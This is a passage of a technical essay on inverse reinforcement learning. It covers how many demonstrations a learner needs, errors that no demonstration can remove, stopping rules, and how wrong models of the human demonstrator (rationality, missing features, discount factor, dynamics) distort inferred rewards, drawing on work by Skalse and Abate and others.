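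About a third of the mazes had no open path to any goal, and the learner often chose these. If the goals are out of reach but the rest of the maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than another. In the jail, the expert also acts at random, but it would do so under any reward, so its actions reveal nothing about the reward. Action entropy is high in both situations, but information gain distinguishes them.

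The warm-up never helped in these simulations. On another set of random environments, devoting a third of the budget to it raised the final loss by about 15%, while cycling throughout roughly tripled the loss. Villin and colleagues also tried choosing the whole sequence of worlds before seeing any demonstration. This nearly matched the adaptive method on those environments but did worse than cycling on the mazes, so at least on the mazes, the learner needed to see the expert's demonstrations to choose worlds well.

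### Errors that no demonstration can remove

If only layout A is available, the learner can estimate the difference between the two penalties as precisely as it likes, but it cannot determine either penalty. Suppose mud and lava both have a penalty of 5, and taking the road has a penalty of 3. An estimate of 0 for both mud and lava fits every demonstration in A. In layout B, an agent that plans with this estimate crosses the mud, which is 2 worse than taking the road, and more demonstrations from A would not reduce that loss.

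Villin and colleagues split the loss in a new world into two parts. The first shrinks roughly as 1/n. The second comes from combinations of weights that matter in the new world but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones, and it stays the same however long the learner continues. Choosing queries well makes the first part shrink faster, but only a different set of worlds can reduce the second.

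A stopping rule that monitors the error in the available worlds can't detect the permanent part. The learner can detect it before the first query, because the directions a world can reveal depend on its dynamics and on the features, but not on the true reward. The learner can therefore check whether a planned new world depends on any direction that the available worlds can't reveal. If it does, the user should add a world before asking the expert for demonstrations.

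### A stopping rule that the learner can't yet compute

For the available worlds themselves, the ellipsoid leads to the bound on the loss mentioned earlier. In the notation used here, Lemma 3.2 of Villin and colleagues limits the loss under every P to g_k(P) × b_k in all rounds after the warm-up, so the learner could stop as soon as

max over P of g_k(P) × b_k ≤ ε.

The gains depend on the true reward, but after the warm-up the estimated gains are within a factor of e² (about 7.4) of the true ones, so multiplying the estimates by 7.4 would make the rule safe. The effective dimension d\* also depends on the true reward in general, but in a world without randomness it is the number of identifiable directions divided by β.

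The larger problem is knowing when the warm-up is over. The learner could estimate how much information it has in the direction it knows least about, but that estimate is reliable only after the warm-up. The bound on the warm-up's length that doesn't depend on the true reward is too large to be useful. With the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments, it contains the factor e^202,000, a number with more than 87,000 digits.

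Even a learner that knew all these quantities would need a long warm-up. If layouts A and B are the only ones available and δ = 0.05, the warm-up takes about 230,000 demonstrations, split evenly between them. By then the bound on the loss is 0.012, so the rule would stop collection immediately for any larger ε. The average loss is then about 0.000004. In the mazes, where trajectories have 100 steps, the same condition requires billions of trajectories, but the experiments ended after 100 trajectories.

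## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Collecting more demonstrations doesn't correct errors that the available worlds don't reveal, or errors that come from a wrong model of the expert. Guarantees for reward learning generally assume that the expert chooses according to the learner's model, including its value of β if it has one; that the reward can be written in the learner's features; that the reward stays the same throughout; and that the demonstrations are independent of one another given the reward. If any of these assumptions is false, the learner's intervals can narrow around a wrong value, and the stopping rule then ends collection while the estimate is still wrong.

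### Keys, changes of mind and habits

*Data for IRL*, a forum post, gives an example of a missing feature. An agent must fetch a key from one corner of a grid before it can open a chest in another, but the learner's description of the state leaves out whether the agent has the key. In the experiment, maximum entropy IRL fit the behaviour by assigning reward along the route and did not recover the connection between the key and the chest.

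Suppose the expert crosses one square going left to fetch the key and crosses it again going right to reach the chest. Left is clearly better without the key and right with it, but the learner sees each action half the time. With β = 1 it infers that the two actions are equally good, and after about 1,540 choices its estimate of the gap between them is 0 ± 0.1.

A change in the reward is just as hard to notice. Suppose the expert's preference reverses after 100 demonstrations in the earlier state with two actions, β = 1 and a gap of 1. By then the originally better action leads by about 46 choices. The new preference reduces that lead by 0.46 per query on average, so the learner needs about 100 more demonstrations before it stops favouring the old action. A learner that stopped at a lead of three, after about six queries, would never detect the change. *Data for IRL* concludes that learning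 human values takes a continuous stream of new data, in which case no stopping point is final.

Habit violates the assumption that the expert's choices are independent. Suppose the expert decides once and then repeats that answer for the next two queries. The rule that stops at a lead of three then always stops after three queries, and its result is wrong whenever the first decision was wrong. This happens 27% of the time, compared with the 4.7% calculated for independent choices. The likelihood can also leave out how people select the situations they demonstrate, as probably happened in the user study by Trinh and colleagues.

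### Confident after 78 queries

A wrong β biases the learner's estimate even when everything else is right. If the true gap and the true β are both 1, the expert picks the better action, a, 73% of the time. As demonstrations accumulate, the log-odds of the expert's choices approach 1. A learner that assumes β = 5 divides them by 5, so its estimate of the gap approaches 0.2.

The learner also overestimates how much information each choice provides. It calculates the Fisher information per query as 5² × 0.197, or about 4.9, and predicts that about 78 queries will give an accuracy of ±0.1. By then the expert has typically chosen a 57 times and b 21 times. The learner reports a gap between 0.1 and 0.3, but the true value is about 16 standard errors from its estimate. A learner with the correct β would have needed 1,950 queries, while one that assumed β = 0.2 would have made about 49,000 and estimated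 a gap of 5.

If β is wrong by the same factor in every state, only the scale of the rewards is wrong, so the best policy and the normalised regret don't change. A test that determines only which action is better, and not by how much, doesn't need β.

The error matters when the learner compares the gap with a fixed amount. With a target error of 0.3 in return, this learner would accept either action, although the worse one loses 1. If a new environment lowers the reward for a by 0.5, the learner's agent switches to b and loses 0.5. The learner can also stop too early if its prior fixes the size of the gap. If it knows that the gap is +1 or −1 and assumes β = 5, a single choice raises its posterior probability that the chosen action is better to 99.3%, so it stops after one query and is wrong 27% of the time.

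### An expert who is more reliable in some places

People are more reliable in familiar situations, so β may differ between states. For example, in the three layouts from the previous section, crossing mud might earn 1 less reward than taking the road, and crossing lava 2 less. An expert who knows mud well but rarely encounters lava might have a β of 2 in layout B, where they choose between mud and the road, and 0.5 in layout C, where they choose between lava and the road.

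The log-odds of taking the road are 2 × 1 = 2 in B and 0.5 × 2 = 1 in C. A learner that assumes β = 1 everywhere therefore estimates a penalty of 2 for mud and 1 for lava, which reverses their order. Its agent behaves correctly in B and C, where the road is best. In layout A, where it must cross mud or lava, it crosses the lava and loses 1 every time. Assuming a different single value of β would not help, because any value makes mud look twice as bad as lava.

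### Which errors the theory tolerates

Skalse's warning that IRL may fail if the model of the person is slightly wrong is based on two papers with Alessandro Abate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) assumes that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that exactly reproduces the expert's policy under the learner's model of the expert. It then examines whether this reward leads to the same optimal policies as the true one, or, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

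| Learner's model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Guaranteed if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Guaranteed only if β is the sole error and is the same in every state |
| Perfectly optimal | Not guaranteed under any error | Not guaranteed, even without an error |
| Entropy-maximising | No simple description of the tolerated errors | Guaranteed only if the sole error is the weight on randomness |

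The entropy-maximising expert is the one in *Inferring Transferable Rewards*, who maximises return plus a bonus for randomness.

The expert who is careless around lava fits the first row. Their most frequent action is the best one in each layout, so a learner that can give every action its own reward learns the right policy in the layouts it has seen, but it can misjudge the trade-off between mud and lava. A traveller who takes the long road because they don't know about a shortcut doesn't fit that row, since their most frequent action isn't the best one.

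Most of the PAC guarantees for the feasible set assume a perfectly optimal expert, which is the model least robust to deviations in the demonstrator's behavior. The β = 1 expert above has a 96% chance of showing both actions within ten queries. A learner that treats every observed action as optimal then concludes that the gap is exactly zero, which excludes the true reward.

These results assume unlimited data, so they don't show that a stopping rule is safe. The learner that stopped after one choice was wrong only about β, and the Boltzmann model is robust to that error with unlimited data.

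Nearly all models also fail when the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor or nearly correct dynamics would give a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed, however small the error in either one.

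Suppose, for example, that an option gives a reward of −905 now and 1,000 one step later, and the alternative is worth 0. An expert with γ = 0.91 values the option at −905 + 910 = 5 and almost always takes it. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can fit the expert's choices perfectly with a reward of 905 now and −1,000 one step later, since 905 − 900 is also 5. This is the true reward with its signs reversed, so an agent that plans with it at γ = 0.91 values the option at −5 and refuses it.

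The same happens when the learner has the wrong dynamics. Suppose a bet wins 100 with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses 100, so it is worth 2 on average. A learner that uses 0.49 instead can explain the expert's bets just as well by inferring that the expert wants to lose.

A learner won't necessarily infer these perverse rewards. In the discount factor example, a prior that favours small rewards would lead it to infer a gain of 5 now and nothing later, which gives the right decision at either value of γ. But the learner would then avoid the perverse rewards because of its prior rather than the demonstrations.

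Skalse and Abate also show that a small change in the expert's policy can reverse the inferred ranking under any model where the policy varies continuously with the reward. With β = 1, the expert chooses action a 50.25% of the time if the gap is 0.01 and 49.75% of the time if it is −0.01, so a bias of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the ranking. Their error measure removes the scale of the reward, so this reversal has the largest possible error, a distance of 1. But someone who planned with the wrong sign would lose only 0.01, so the result matters less to a user whose target error is in units of return. The examples with the discount factor and the bet are worse because the loss in them has no such limit.

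Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, but their construction biases the person at exactly the actions that the learner happens to record, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most

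(2/c) × the average divergence between the person's choices and the model's.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the bandit section, averaged over the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak. Better models of people then give better bounds on the reward error.

The constant c can make the bound useless. For the learner that assumes β = 5, with gaps known to lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.17 and the divergence is 0.77, which gives a bound of about 9. The actual squared error is 0.64, and gaps in that range could never produce a squared error above 4. Hong and colleagues show that log-concavity itself can fail in simple navigation problems.

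Their experiments used gridworlds and the Lunar Lander game, with simulated biases and with demonstrations from real people. They report that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward in either case. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), the learner inferred rewards much less accurately when it assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 than when it modelled the person's irrationalities correctly. One simulated person looked at most four steps ahead and went for a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. The learner inferred from this that the nearby reward was almost as good. These results are compatible if natural biases are only sometimes small. None of the experiments tested when a learner should stop collecting demonstrations.

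### Demonstrators who are known to be imperfect

Bad demonstrations can be useful if the learner knows how bad they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study a learner that watches one optimal expert and several weaker ones. For each weaker expert, the learner knows a number ξ, the most value that expert's policy can lose from any state relative to an optimal policy.

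On the six-by-six grid from the opening section, the optimal expert's detour showed only that x + 0.9y is at least about 32.5, where x and y are the penalties for the two bad squares. Suppose a second person takes the direct route, and the learner knows that this route returns at most 50 less than the best one. The best route returns 48.5, so the direct route, which returns 81 − x − 0.9y, must return at least −1.5. Therefore x + 0.9y is at most 82.5. The learner can now rule out a penalty of 400, which it could not do with any number of demonstrations from the optimal expert.

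In general, each weaker expert limits how much the optimal expert's rejected actions can cost:

A(s, a) ≤ ξ / (d(s) × π(a | s)),

where π is the weaker expert's policy and d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits it makes to s, from whichever starting state gives the tightest limit. (The paper's own sum over actions has a slip: as printed, it covers only actions that the weaker expert never takes, so every term is zero. It should cover those that the optimal expert never takes.) A weaker expert who behaves just like the optimal one adds nothing. The most informative one behaves very differently and still loses little.

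Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, estimating this smaller feasible set requires at least as much data as estimating the ordinary one, and can require much more if the weaker experts rarely take some of their actions. Their algorithm samples uniformly for a number of rounds fixed in advance, and it requires the smallest probability with which those experts take an action as an input. The estimate also depends on ξ being correct. If the learner assumes that the second person loses at most 40 when they really lose 44.5, it infers that x + 0.9y is at most 72.5 and excludes the true value of 77.

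An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers what happens when no demonstrator is optimal. The expert acts as if the reward weights were slightly different from the true ones. This covers a person who is a little mistaken about the task, and also one whose β differs from the assumed value, since that only rescales the weights. After the warm-up, the loss in each available world is then at most a constant times

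g_k(P) × b_k + ε_mis,

where ε_mis is the most that the expert's own policy loses in any of those worlds. The product shrinks with more data, but ε_mis doesn't. For a wrong β, it grows with the square of the relative error in β. A rule that stops when the product falls below ε has therefore certified a loss of about ε plus a multiple of an amount that it can't see in the data.

The lemma covers only small mistakes. In the state with two actions, a gap of 1 and an assumed β of 5, the lemma's condition can hold only if the true β is between 4 and 6, so the lemma doesn't apply to the expert with β = 1.

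### Measuring β, and checking the fit

Estimating β together with the reward can't work in the two-action state, because the expert's choices depend only on the product of β and the gap. If the learner knows only that β lies between 0.5 and 5, even unlimited data can only narrow the gap to between 0.2 and 2. A rule that stops only once the gap is known to within ±0.1 would therefore never stop. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations doesn't let a learner recover both the reward and the behaviour model from one data set. Hong and colleagues mention that Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and found this difficult without prior knowledge.

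A calibration stage avoids the problem by having the expert choose between options whose values the learner already knows, such as sums of money. When the known gap is 1, the log-odds of the expert's choices equal β. If β is also 1, measuring it to within 10% takes about 1,950 choices, and measuring it to within about 50% takes 78. Using the most informative gap instead reduces the 1,950 to about 875. Any remaining percentage error in β carries over to every estimated gap, so the final interval has to include it.

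Calibration also assumes that people are as reliable in the task as in the test. Someone who chooses carefully between sums of money may be much less careful on an icy bend. The mud and lava example shows what happens if β differs between the test and the task.

Testing the learned reward on held-out demonstrations often can't detect an error caused by a wrong model of the demonstrator. The learner with β = 5 and a gap of 0.2 predicts that the expert will choose action a 73% of the time, which is the expert's actual rate in that state. In the framework of Skalse and Abate, the learned reward reproduces the expert's policy by definition, so new choices from the same environment can't reveal that the reward is wrong.

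Demonstrations from a different environment are a better test. After training on layouts B and C, the learner predicts that the expert will cross the mud in layout A 27% of the time. If the expert finds that choice confusing and has a β of 0.1 there, they will actually cross it 52.5% of the time. About 30 demonstrations would usually be enough to show that something is wrong, but not whether β varies or the reward depends on something the learner has left out.

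If the learner trains on equal numbers of demonstrations from all three layouts, it has to explain three choices with two penalties. The best fit is about 1.50 for mud and 1.35 for lava, so the agent still crosses the lava in A. The predictions are off by only about six percentage points in each layout, and detecting the misfit takes several hundred held-out choices.

A wider class of rewards removes the misfit. If mud and lava can have different penalties in different layouts, the learner reproduces all three choices exactly and crosses the mud in A, as the 2022 result guarantees. But held-out choices from these layouts can no longer reveal a problem. As Skalse and Abate suggest, narrowing the class can help instead, provided that it still contains the true reward, because it may exclude perverse rewards like the one that reversed the cost and the return. In a fourth layout, the learner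 with the wider class must rely on two conflicting comparisons. B and C imply that lava is better than mud by 1, while A implies that it is worse by 0.1.
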